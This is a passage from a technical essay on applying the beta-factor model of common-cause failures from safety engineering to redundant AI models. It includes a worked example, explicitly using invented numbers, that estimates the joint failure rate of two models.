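| 50% | 5.3% | 0.50% |

The assumption matters most for accurate models. At an error rate of 1%, a β of only 10% makes joint failures about eleven times as frequent as they would be under independence. A benchmark of 500 items would probably contain no joint failures in either case.

Under IEC 61508, an engineer answers about 40 questions about topics such as physical separation, staff training and diversity of design. The score gives a β between 0.5% and 5% for the electronics that process signals, and between 1% and 10% for sensors and equipment such as valves. Even a perfect score therefore leaves some common failures. An older method by Humphreys allows values from 0.01% to 30%.

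These values have a weak basis. Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015), in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, write that the available figures come mostly from expert judgement and the nuclear industry. They reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations and found values of 11% to 20% for different kinds of equipment, compared with 5% to 7% in a 2013 handbook. Some installations had no common-cause failures in certain equipment groups, while others had many. An engineer who used only the records from an installation with none would have set β to zero for that equipment.

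Even good records don't determine β precisely. In one group of level sensors, 54 failed, 13 of them in three common events that disabled nine, two and two sensors. Counting sensors gives 13/54, or 24%. Counting each event as the failure of one pair gives 6/47, or 13%. The model allows only single failures and failures of the whole group, so an event that disables two of four sensors doesn't fit it. Hauge and colleagues also criticize the standard's checklist because an improvement such as better separation may leave β unchanged.

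For AI models, the practice of assuming a minimum β is more useful than the values usually assumed. Models A and B from the first section, which each err on 10% of items and both fail on 5.5%, have a β of 53%. A developer who used the standard's β of 10% would expect them to fail together on only 1.8% of items. A better minimum would come from measuring β for pairs of comparable models on several kinds of data.

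The statistical model also needs care when the AI models differ in accuracy. Tunctürk and colleagues apply the common share to the failures of the strongest model. That model hardly ever failed, so raising the share from 0% to 100% raised their upper estimate of a three-model vote's failure rate only from 6.1% to 7.1%. Their method leaves out causes that affect only the two weaker models, which together can outvote the strongest. The program that counts the votes can also fail. If it failed on 5% of inputs, the estimated failure rate for these three models would rise from 3.5–6.1% to 8.3–10.8%. Better models could lower that estimate, but not below 5%.

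### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. A developer has tested models F and G on four benchmarks of 1,000 items each:

| Benchmark | F wrong | G wrong | Both wrong | Same answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 10% | 3% | 86% |
| 2 | 11% | 10% | 4% | 86% |
| 3 | 10% | 12% | 5% | 87% |
| 4 | 12% | 11% | 6% | 87% |

To predict the joint failure rate on a fifth dataset, the developer converts each rate p to log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). The four values are −3.48, −3.18, −2.94 and −2.75, with a mean of −3.09 and a variance of 0.098. Sampling error accounts for about 0.025 of that variance, which leaves a τ² of 0.073. The squared standard error of the mean is 0.098 / 4, or 0.024. With four benchmarks, t has two degrees of freedom and equals 4.30, so the interval is

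−3.09 ± 4.30 × √(0.073 + 0.024) = −3.09 ± 1.34.

Converted back, the prediction interval for the joint failure rate on the fifth dataset is 1.2% to 14.8%. The 95% confidence interval for the mean is narrower, at 2.7% to 7.0%, and a developer who treated the benchmarks as groups and planned for the worst one would use 6%. The prediction interval is wide mainly because there are only four benchmarks. Eight benchmarks with the same spread would give an interval of 2.2% to 8.5%.

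The new data then arrive without labels, and F and G give the same answer on only 77% of the items. At least one of them must be wrong on the other 23%, compared with 13% or 14% on the benchmarks. This suggests the new data may not be exchangeable with the old, but it doesn't show whether joint failures have increased.

The developer labels 200 of the new items at random. Both models are right on 142, only F is wrong on 18, only G is wrong on 22, and both are wrong on 18, for a joint failure rate of 9% (Wilson interval 5.8% to 13.8%). These 200 items give a narrower range than the 4,000 benchmark items did because they come from the new data.

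The developer can also combine the two sources by using the prediction from the benchmarks as a starting belief and updating it with the new labels. The interval then becomes roughly 4.6% to 11.7%, centred on 7.3%. This pulls the estimate towards the benchmarks, which is hard to justify after such a drop in agreement, so relying on the labelled items alone is safer here.

They also give a direct estimate of redundancy. G is right on 18 of the 36 items that F misses, or 50%, with an interval of 34% to 66%. Halving the width of that interval would take about 800 labelled items in total.

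F and G gave the same wrong answer on 12 of the 18 joint failures. If the developer had labelled only the disagreements and assumed that matching answers were right, they would have estimated a joint failure rate of 3%, the same as on the best of the four benchmarks.
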